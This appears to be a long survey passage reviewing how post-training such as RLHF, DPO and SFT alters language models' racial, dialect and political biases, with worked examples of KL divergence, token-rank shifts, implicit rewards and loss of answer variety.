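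The researchers attributed the larger bias scores to RLHF making the model more certain of its answers in general. Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely words, has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.6, log-odds of 1 become 1/0.6, or about 1.67. When the researchers applied that temperature to models without RLHF, the bias scores were close to those of the RLHF models. A larger log-odds score can therefore come from greater confidence, with no new prejudice. Greater confidence can't explain a case like Qwen's preference for China in the geopolitical test, because multiplying an initial lean of almost zero leaves it almost zero.

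In Ganguli and colleagues' third test, a bias changed direction during training. A law professor describes a student, including their race, and asks whether to admit them to a popular class. The score is the probability of "yes" for a Black student minus the probability for an otherwise identical white student. With an added instruction not to consider race, the largest model's score rose from −15 percentage points at 50 RLHF steps to zero at about 600 and +10 at 1,000. Someone who tested the model only at 600 steps would have concluded that RLHF had removed the bias. Without the instruction, the score also moved toward zero as training went on but never reached it.

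### Tests that never name the group

Covert tests imply a person's group without stating it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two accents. They used text in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE translation has "I am" instead of "I be". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". For a given adjective, the association score is the average over tweet pairs of

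log [ P(adjective | AAE tweet) / P(adjective | SAE tweet) ]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The main dataset has 2,019 pairs with matched meanings, so the dialect is the only intended difference. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. For the overt test, they named the racial group directly.

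To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the favourability of each model's top adjectives from −2 to +2. Favourability rose from 0.22 to 1.05 in the overt test, but the change in the covert test, from −1.15 to −1.03, was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). GPT-3.5 described African Americans in positive terms but still associated their dialect with negative ones, a pattern consistent with hidden bias.

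According to the abstract, human feedback exacerbates the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. That is accurate, but all of the widening came from a change in the overt stereotypes. The discussion also links human feedback to stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison doesn't establish. Covert stereotypes were slightly stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3 (0.187 against 0.153), but the difference was again within chance (p = 0.3). The averages come from only nine prompts, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in more than human feedback, so differences between their results may not be due to human feedback alone.

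The covert stereotypes plausibly survive because, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, a model keeps its old preference between two answers if both receive the same reward. In practice, the reward may itself be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American text and often gave it lower scores. Preference optimisation against such a reward model could make the bias worse.

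### Training models to test covert bias

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did their own post-training in *Aligning to What?* to avoid the problem of comparing different companies' releases. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using three methods: DPO, ORPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) and RLOO (reinforcement learning with a reward model). They repeated DPO with Mistral 7B as the base model, with two other preference datasets, and for three passes through the data instead of one. They also measured Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training.

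Barnhart and colleagues conclude that RLHF did not meaningfully change covert bias and that current alignment techniques are inadequate for such tasks. Their averages for personality traits are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. In the table, a positive number means an association with AAE, and the last column is the score for unfavourable traits minus the score for favourable ones.

| Llama 3 8B | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference |
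|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Meta's Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model associates both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and does not associate neutral traits with either dialect in particular. The difference column is therefore important, because if post-training made every adjective more likely after an AAE tweet, the first two columns would both rise without the model becoming more hostile to AAE speakers.

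On either reading, DPO made covert bias worse. The association with unfavourable traits rose by more than half, and the difference between unfavourable and favourable associations more than doubled. The difference between low-prestige and high-prestige occupations also rose, from about 0.10 in the base model to 0.43 after DPO. Meta's post-training cut the association with unfavourable traits by more than half, which would look like a large improvement on its own. But it cut the association with favourable traits by even more, so the difference ended somewhat above the base model's. The averages come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

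The null results on covert bias are weak evidence about RLHF in general, because some of the training barely improved the models' answers and stronger training might still change the bias. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights. They scored 1,000 answers from each model with two independent reward models. On one of these, the base model averaged 0.062, the ORPO and RLOO versions 0.062 and 0.064, and Meta's Instruct version 0.095. DPO reached 0.071, about a quarter of the way from the base model to Meta's version. DPO on Mistral slightly lowered the average.

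Barnhart and colleagues also report that SFT before DPO "calcifies" bias. DPO moved the trait associations in meaning-matched text by an average of 0.053 after SFT, compared with 0.175 without it. SFT may have this effect, but the shift may also be smaller because a model that has already learned the answer format from SFT has less left to learn from DPO. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that ordinary harmlessness data doesn't reliably reduce dialect bias as a by-product, and sometimes increases it.

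Their overt results also differ from Hofmann and colleagues'. When the prompt named the racial group, the traits that the models associated most with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model, including Meta's. So models that show prejudice against an implied group don't always describe that group favourably when it is named. The overt test used only eight group labels, compared with thousands of tweets in the covert test, and the researchers acknowledge that its results are noisy.

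### Overt and covert tests on the same models

A clean test for hidden bias must measure both overt and covert bias in the base model and in the post-trained model. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*, using 9,232 prompts. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to, for example, a revolver. In the implicit prompts, they had it assign the words "black" and "white" to a revolver and a wallet. The other items concerned guilt and negative traits.

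| Llama 3 70B | Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative item |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Post-trained | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training appears to have nearly eliminated the explicit bias and increased the implicit one, but both results have problems. The base model's 49.6% agreement rate is about what random answers would give, so the model may not have held the stereotype in any useful sense. The implicit result has a bigger problem because "black" and "white" are also colours. When Sun and colleagues added a phrase specifying that they meant colour, the post-trained model's figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they instead used names associated with Black and white Americans, it fell to 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction.

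Sun and colleagues interpret this as a kind of race blindness, in which the post-trained model doesn't recognise that the ambiguous prompt could be about race and so doesn't apply its learned caution. The implicit test may instead mostly measure associations with the colour black, which English already links to bad and dangerous things. The result with names supports this second reading, at least as a description of what the 91.4% measures. Sun and colleagues' explanation could still matter in practice, because a user who writes ambiguously about "black" and "white" may mean people. The percentage also measures how consistent the preference is rather than how strong. The model gave only its most likely answer to each prompt, so even a slight preference could produce a figure near 100% if it was consistent.

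Larger audits from 2026 cover more kinds of bias but only post-trained models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate AAE and SAE tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The bias against AAE was mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and it grew when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference rose by 52%. Employers who rank applicants compare them side by side, so a test that presents one text at a time may understate the effect of the bias on their decisions.

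Kondapally and colleagues also ran an overt version and report that overt bias was generally as large as covert bias or larger, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. But their overt prompts name the speaker's dialect, not the speaker's race. A model could have learned to avoid biased answers when a prompt says "African American" without learning to avoid them when it names a dialect. The pattern also depended on the format. With separate ratings, naming the dialect reduced the bias of two of the three models.

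They then tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the SAE translation. The standardised difference shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, and the gains were less reliable when the tweets appeared side by side. This was a more demanding trial than Barnhart and colleagues' because the training data targeted the bias under test, yet it only partly reduced the bias.

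In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested seven released models with about 45,000 prompts covering caste, race, gender and six other dimensions. They argue that models counter stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. Their figures only partly support this. On the most obvious task, choosing which of two people should get a job or a resource, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer every time it chose. On sentence completion, a less obvious task, it refused 1.6% of the time and 57% of its answers were stereotyped. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, the model gave stereotyped answers more often on the obvious task. The expected pattern does appear on another obvious task, judging which of two scenarios is more plausible, where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped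 option only 16% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues' finding about refusals is more persuasive. In fill-in-the-blank questions about caste, the models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions such as "polluted" but only 1.0% of those with positive ones such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group in both cases. Refusing to insult a low-status group while still praising a high-status one moves the bias rather than removing it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to safety training, which is likely, since base models rarely refuse anything. But they didn't test base models, so they can't show how much stereotyping there was before that training.

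### Political questionnaires

Questionnaires measure political lean by presenting statements that one side is more likely to endorse. One statement from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, is that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, and agreeing with it counts as economically left. Many studies instead use the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that places people on an economic axis and a social one.

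Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used 89 statements from both sources. They put each one in three wordings, including one that reversed its politics, and combined these with ten ways of asking for a response. Eleven models answered each version three times, for 88,110 answers in total. Nine of the ten prompt styles let the model write freely, and a classifier then labelled the answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements of each side, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. The final score is

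lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, as does one that stays neutral throughout.

The base models scored around zero overall, and the post-trained versions scored further left in all three open families tested (Falcon, Llama and Mistral). No model was clearly on the right. Even the most left-leaning models scored only about the middle of the left-wing range, and GPT-4 was close to the centre, so post-training does not always produce a strong lean.

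The near-zero base scores are less informative than they look, because an average near zero can conceal large swings between prompts. When Faulborn and colleagues used the words "Give your opinion on the provided statement", the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left, but it scored strongly right with "Please respond to the provided statement". The base models also gave many answers that the classifier couldn't label confidently, which left wide margins of error. The leftward shift is still fairly credible, because the post-trained models stayed on the left under most prompts.

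Researchers disagree about whether the lean comes from training data or post-training. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it tested leaned left, and attributed this mainly to training data because models with different designs and training methods gave such similar results. But post-trained models also have similar post-training, so their agreement fits either explanation. Faulborn and colleagues' matched pairs point towards post-training, but not decisively, because the base models' answers were so unstable.

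A model's measured political lean also depends on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 agreed with the World Values Survey item about government responsibility, which counts as left. It also agreed with a Political Compass item that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as right. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of several models, and criticise it for loaded wording and irrelevant items, including one about astrology.

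Tam makes a more basic objection to forced-choice questionnaires. A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and its pick may happen to match what the questionnaire codes as progressive. The format would then have created the apparent lean. Llama 3.1 usually gave balanced replies to Tam's unfinished sentences, although Tam also found partisan structure inside the network.

The objection is strongest against tests that accept only "agree" or "disagree". Faulborn and colleagues mostly allowed free answers and included a neutral category, and they still found the post-trained models further left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) replaced the questionnaire with role-play over several turns. Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale where +100 is the most liberal, and the eighth, Grok, had an average that was not distinguishable from neutral. *Navigating the digital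 spectrum* used forced choices, but ordered the options so that a tendency to pick a certain place in the list would pull the score towards the centre. The larger post-trained models still came out mostly left-libertarian. In the geopolitical test, Bladon and Bent found that letting models reason in writing rarely changed the direction of a preference.

A more practical reply is that people do ask assistants for verdicts. A voter may ask which side of a referendum to support and insist on one answer. Faulborn and colleagues mention voting-advice tools, news selection and summaries as uses in which a lean could matter. For a voter who wants a verdict, it makes little difference whether the model has a stable ideology or only a default that appears under pressure. Tam's format is the better guide to what the model writes when nobody presses it. A model can be balanced in one setting and partisan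 in the other, so a single score for political lean omits information that users would want.

### Which outcomes each test can detect

The table applies the four possible outcomes to the tests, assuming that researchers run each test on both models in a matched pair.

| Test | Removed | Moved | Hidden | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Only for prompts like the test's own | Yes, if the stereotype reverses; a shift to "can't be determined" needs a separate count | No | Yes, if the base model can answer the questions |
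| Occupation sentences | Ambiguous, because "their" also gives zero | Yes, with separate counts for each pronoun | No | Yes, after allowing for greater confidence |
| Overt and covert tests together | Only for the cues tested | Yes, if both favourable and unfavourable traits are scored | Yes | Yes, if the covert score starts near zero and rises |
| Political questionnaires | No, because zero can also mean inconsistent answers | Yes, along the left–right scale | No | Only if the base model gives consistent answers |

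No single test can establish that a bias is gone, because a different prompt might still bring it out. Hidden bias is easier to demonstrate, since one covert test that still finds the old association is enough, provided that the test really measures the group in question. The "black" and "white" prompts used by Sun and colleagues are too ambiguous to meet that condition, and the dialect tweets used by Hofmann and colleagues come closer. However, only Sun and colleagues cleanly compare a base model with its own post-trained version. Running the dialect test and a test with named groups on several base models and their fully post-trained versions would combine the strengths of the two studies.

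## Measuring the shift in next-word probabilities

Bias tests cover only the questions their designers thought of, but comparing next-token probabilities requires no test questions. Researchers run a base model and its post-trained version on the same text and compare the probabilities they give for the next token at every position. The two models can be compared token by token because they normally share a vocabulary. The comparison detects any change in wording, whether it concerns facts, opinions, politeness or layout, but doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change.

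### KL divergence and its two directions

Write b for the base model's probability of a token and p for the post-trained model's. The KL divergence of the post-trained model from the base is

KL(p ‖ b) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/b)

KL(p ‖ b) is the same measure as in the RLHF penalty, applied to single tokens instead of whole answers. It averages over tokens from the post-trained model, p, while KL(b ‖ p) averages over tokens from the base model, b.

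Suppose that only three tokens are possible. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the post-trained model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Then

KL(p ‖ b) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.3) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.2) = 0.529 − 0.106 − 0.046 ≈ 0.38 nats

KL(b ‖ p) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.08) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.02) = −0.294 + 0.397 + 0.461 ≈ 0.56 nats

Both numbers measure the same change, but the second is larger because it gives more weight to the tokens that post-training suppressed, which the base model produces half the time.

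The direction of the KL divergence can matter a lot when measuring bias. Suppose a base model uses an insult 5% of the time at some position, and post-training cuts this to one in a million while scaling up everything else in proportion. KL(p ‖ b) is then about 0.05 nats and KL(b ‖ p) about 0.49. If post-training had instead introduced the insult, the two values would be swapped. KL(p ‖ b) is therefore better at detecting what post-training adds, and KL(b ‖ p) at detecting what it removes.

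Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team avoided the choice in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. This is the mean of KL(b ‖ m) and KL(p ‖ m), where m = (b + p)/2 is the average of the two models' distributions. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. In the three-token example, it is about 0.11. KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token the first can produce. This is a problem when researchers store only each model's most likely tokens.

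### Token ranks and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler measure that uses the base model's ranking of tokens instead of their probabilities. They had the post-trained model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the preceding tokens of the answer, then looked up how it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. A position is unshifted if that token was the base model's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

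For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly higher than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues quote for the three pairs they tested. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Words that conveyed the facts of an answer were usually unshifted. In one example, both models ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

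These 2023 figures are for models with 7 billion parameters, but *The Imitation Game* (2026) found similar ones for SFT on reasoning problems. It found far fewer shifts after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards only for correct final answers.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
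| SFT on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Lin and colleagues took their result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format and style to use with people. Zhou and colleagues' evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could produce a good assistant. Lin and colleagues also supported it with an experiment that involved no further training. They gave base models a fixed prompt, called URIAL, containing instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some post-trained ones on their evaluation.

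If the hypothesis also held for bias, a post-trained model's opinions would mostly be the base model's opinions in politer language. Token ranks can't establish this. In the worked example, the position counts as unshifted because the first choice is the same before and after post-training, even though the second answer has fallen from 30% to 8% and the third from 20% to 2%. If the three tokens stood for three political opinions, someone who asked the question many times would see two of them much less often after post-training, but the rank measure wouldn't detect this loss of variety.

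### Tests of the hypothesis

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final linear layer turns the result into a score for every token. They trained only this final layer of the base model to imitate the post-trained model's probabilities and froze the other layers. The modified model can change the style of its output, but it still processes the text as the base model does.

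For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the new output layer reproduced all the gains on tests of toxic and unsafe answers. On average, it recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the improvement on school mathematics problems. Retraining this one layer raised the 7B model's mathematics score from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for Meta's chat version. Prompting with URIAL recovered much less of the change, reaching only 4.9%. The new layer also brought the KL divergence between next-word probabilities close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but some divergence remained at later positions.

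Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training is partly superficial and partly deeper. Their result shows that adjusting the output layer can't reproduce all of post-training's effects, at least for these models. Whether the rest counts as deep depends on what "superficial" means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object to Chen and colleagues' definition because they see no reason to reserve the word for knowledge that a linear layer can read.

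They propose measuring the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on school mathematics from at most 29.6% to 72.2%.

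The same study also found that post-training had a large effect. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little, and the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that some of this may be because developers had included the test's training problems in post-training. Their method gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, so it can show that a change needs little information but not that it needs a lot. They also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis a matter of degree.

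More importantly for bias, a change that takes little information to describe can have serious consequences. The instruction "always side with the landlord" is about 30 bytes long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that adapting a model often takes only kilobytes, but that could be enough to describe a complete political outlook.

Other work from 2026 suggests that "mostly style" is too simple a description, even for ordinary abilities. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that style stops improving after about 100 training examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. In its own experiments with a small OLMo 2 model, minimal SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits a version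 of the hypothesis in selected models but doesn't establish that post-training affects only style.

Laubrock (2026) tested the distinction between knowledge and its expression more directly in *Represented but misread*. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' answers mostly didn't use this information, and post-training made the answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models answered badly although their activations contained the right answer, and post-training fixed this. The results largely agree with the hypothesis's claim about what the models represent. But the changes to the authorship judgments came from early layers rather than the output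 layer, and they corrected some answers and made others wrong, so post-training changed more than style.

### The difference between two models as a reward

KL divergence and token ranks measure how much the probabilities changed. Finding out which answers gained and which lost requires a score for each token. The formula for the optimum of RLHF provides one when we solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log(p(y|x)/b(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt x

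The log-ratio is therefore an implicit reward, meaning the reward that would have turned the base model into the post-trained one. In the worked example, the three tokens have log-ratios of +0.59, −1.32 and −2.30. The log-ratio can be computed for almost any two models, so it doesn't show that such a reward was used in training. For a matched pair, the implicit reward also includes whatever SFT changed, though SFT uses no reward.

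Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran into a practical problem with this score in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which is mainly about the values reward models inherit from the language models they start from. A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given position. Suppose the base model gives one of them a probability of 10⁻¹² and the post-trained model gives it 10⁻⁸. Neither model will produce it in practice, but its log-ratio is 9.2, ranking it far above any token that people will actually see.

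They corrected this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½(b + p) × (log p − log b)

The tokens in the worked example now score +0.41, −0.25 and −0.25, while the nonsense token scores about 0.00000005. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every score without changing its size, which isn't true of the individual terms of a KL divergence. The tokens with the biggest gains therefore become the ones with the biggest losses.

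To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and altered models. When the prompt used the same chat template as the training, four of the scores, including the mixture-weighted one, ranked all ten words at the top. Without the template, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with one weighted only by the altered model's probabilities, and they preferred the mixture-weighted score because it is symmetric. The test was easy because they looked for changes in one-word answers, which they had trained the model to change.

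They also used the score to compare assistants from different developers. On the "greatest thing ever" question, the token that gained most from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B was "Freedom". The two tokens that lost most were "**", which starts bold text, and "Love". Because the score ranks the whole vocabulary, it can reveal differences in values that nobody had thought to test for, but someone still has to separate them from differences in formatting.

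A drawback of the weighting is that it also gives low scores to rare answers that matter. If post-training raised the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, the mixture-weighted score would be about 0.003, less than a hundredth of the first token's score in the worked example, even though an assistant with millions of users would give that reply regularly.

### Small distances with large effects

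A small average divergence can accompany an important change in behaviour. In an invented example, a model writes 100 tokens about a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, and one of those tokens names the party in the right. The base model gives the tenant a 60% probability and the landlord 40%, and the post-trained model reverses these probabilities. If nothing else changes, KL(p ‖ b) is 0.08 nats at that position and 0.0008 on average over the answer. Another post-trained model keeps the base model's probabilities for the verdict but uses a warmer tone, which adds 0.5 nats of divergence at each of 20 tokens. Its average is 0.1 nats, more than a hundred times the first model's, though its more likely verdict is unchanged.

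The rank measure does no better, because "Landlord" was the base model's second choice and the position therefore counts as marginal. In any forced choice between two letters that take up nearly all the probability, the post-trained model's pick will be the base model's first or second choice, so even a preference as strong as the one Bladon and Bent found in Qwen's post-trained model would never appear among the shifted tokens.

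Chen and colleagues give an example in which a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330, a total of $694. Given the chat model's preceding working, the base model ranked 8 as the most likely choice for a digit in the answer, while the chat model ranked 6 highest. Their base model with a retrained output layer copied the chat model's orderly style but wrote $894.

The Qwen Pilot Team measured the effect of such tokens by swapping them. They mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With one training method, SimpleRL, the JS divergence between the two models was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. Replacing 3.9% of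 tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the opposite experiment, replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to 8%.

Most of these decisive positions would not count as shifted on Lin and colleagues' scale. Where the JS divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's most probable word was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time with SimpleRL and more than 80% with DAPO, a less restrained method. In roughly 30% of cases, it was also the base model's most probable word.

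The swapped tokens often looked interchangeable to a reader, which weakens the argument that a change is harmless if it affects only words of style. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) built a method on the same effect in *Nudging*. They found that base models tend to be uncertain where their post-trained versions would choose a different token, so they let a small assistant model supply words whenever a large base model was unsure. In one case, the assistant contributed phrases such as "So, let's", and the base model then reasoned step by step to the right answer. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 33.8% over eleven tasks on its own and 57.9% when the 7B chat model supplied about 10% of its tokens. The 70B chat model averaged 56.7%. This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because the base model evidently had most of the ability, but it also means that a few stylistic words can determine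 whether the model uses it.

These experiments measured accuracy, but the same swap would work with a bias score. Researchers could insert the post-trained model's tokens into the base model's answers a few at a time and record when the bias appears. That would identify the tokens responsible for it, which an average distance can't do.

### Which text, and whose answers

The size of the measured shift also depends on the text. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the base model Qwen3-14B that were trained on mathematics in different ways. The table gives the KL divergence from the base model, in nats, for one SFT version and the reinforcement learning version.

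| Training | Mathematics problems | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 |

SFT shifted the model's next-word probabilities more than four times as much as reinforcement learning did on mathematics, and about fifteen times as much on general instructions. Yet reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the mathematics problems more, raising it from 60.4% to 87.8%, compared with 77.2% for SFT. Some of the extra shift was unhelpful. Another SFT version had learned to insert words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which belong to working through a problem, when asked to write a resignation email.

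Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that the pretrained and post-trained models' next-word probabilities diverge most in the first few tokens of an answer, where the post-trained model adopts its assistant's manner. Averaging the divergence over long answers therefore gives a smaller number than averaging over short ones, even for the same pair of models.

Lin and colleagues, Huan and colleagues and the Qwen Pilot Team all scored text that the post-trained model had written. At each position, the base model is given the start of a well-organised answer and has to predict only the next token. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can produce a good answer once it has the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Their 77.7% is thus the rate at which the two models agree when both are given the post-trained model's text so far. If each wrote its own answer, the two would soon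 diverge. The post-trained model's text also contains little of what post-training removed, so researchers who want to measure what was removed should score the base model's answers as well.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) provides a third result, this time on text written by people. It found that post-training worsened the match with people's responses in every area of psychology it examined. To measure bias, the text must also contain places where a model could take a side. A mathematics solution has no token where a model chooses between China and Japan, so two models could have almost identical probabilities on thousands of solutions and still disagree about which country was in the right.

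## Loss of variety and of likeness to human behaviour

Most bias scores are averages, and an average can stay the same while the answers behind it become much less varied. For example, a base model asked many times how immigration should change might answer "less" 30% of the time, "the same" 40% and "more" 30%, while its post-trained version answers "the same" 98% of the time and gives each of the other answers 1%. On a scale from −1 ("less") to +1 ("more"), both models average zero, so subtracting the scores shows no effect, even though the share of answers favouring change has fallen from 60% to 2%. This loss of variety may partly explain why post-trained models are worse than base models at predicting what people do in many experiments.

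### Measuring variety across repeated answers

To measure variety, researchers sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them with each other. For multiple-choice questions, they can use the entropy, −Σ p log p, divided by its maximum. A value of 0 means the model always gives the same answer, and 1 means it gives all answers equally often. The two models in the example score 0.99 and 0.10.

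Comparing written answers requires a measure of how much two texts differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used several such measures on sets of 16 answers. The simplest measures variety of wording by counting the different runs of one to five tokens, with an adjustment for length because longer answers contain more of them by chance.

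Embedding distance is closer to a measure of meaning. A separate neural network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the score is the average over all pairs. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers the set effectively contains. Researchers put the 16 × 16 similarities in a matrix, divide it by 16, find its eigenvalues λ and compute

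Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is 1 if all the answers are identical and 16 if no two have anything in common.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers express one opinion in identical words, the other four express a second opinion in identical words, and the embeddings of the two opinions are at right angles. Of the 120 pairs of answers, 48 are mixed, so the mean embedding distance is 0.4. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.75. If post-training leaves only one dissenting answer, the distance falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to 1.26, even though the majority opinion hasn't changed.

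These measures can disagree. Karouzos and colleagues found that one model's distinct-phrase score on creative writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model's stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied.

A measure based on wording can also exaggerate the variety of a base model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, sampling ten answers to each and grouping those that shared enough word pairs. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. Answers that make the same claim in different words land in different groups, so 9.26 is probably well above the number of distinct opinions. The paper nevertheless treats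 the base model's variety as real diversity of knowledge.

### Why preference optimisation favours the majority

The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts a loss of variety whenever raters disagree. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model is even between them. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a reward model fits these preferences if it scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimum adds this difference, divided by β, to the reference log-odds, which are zero here. With β at 0.1, the new log-odds are 10 × log 1.5. The odds are therefore 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A about 98% of the time. In general,

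new odds = reference odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

The table gives the model's probability of answering A when the reference model is even.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

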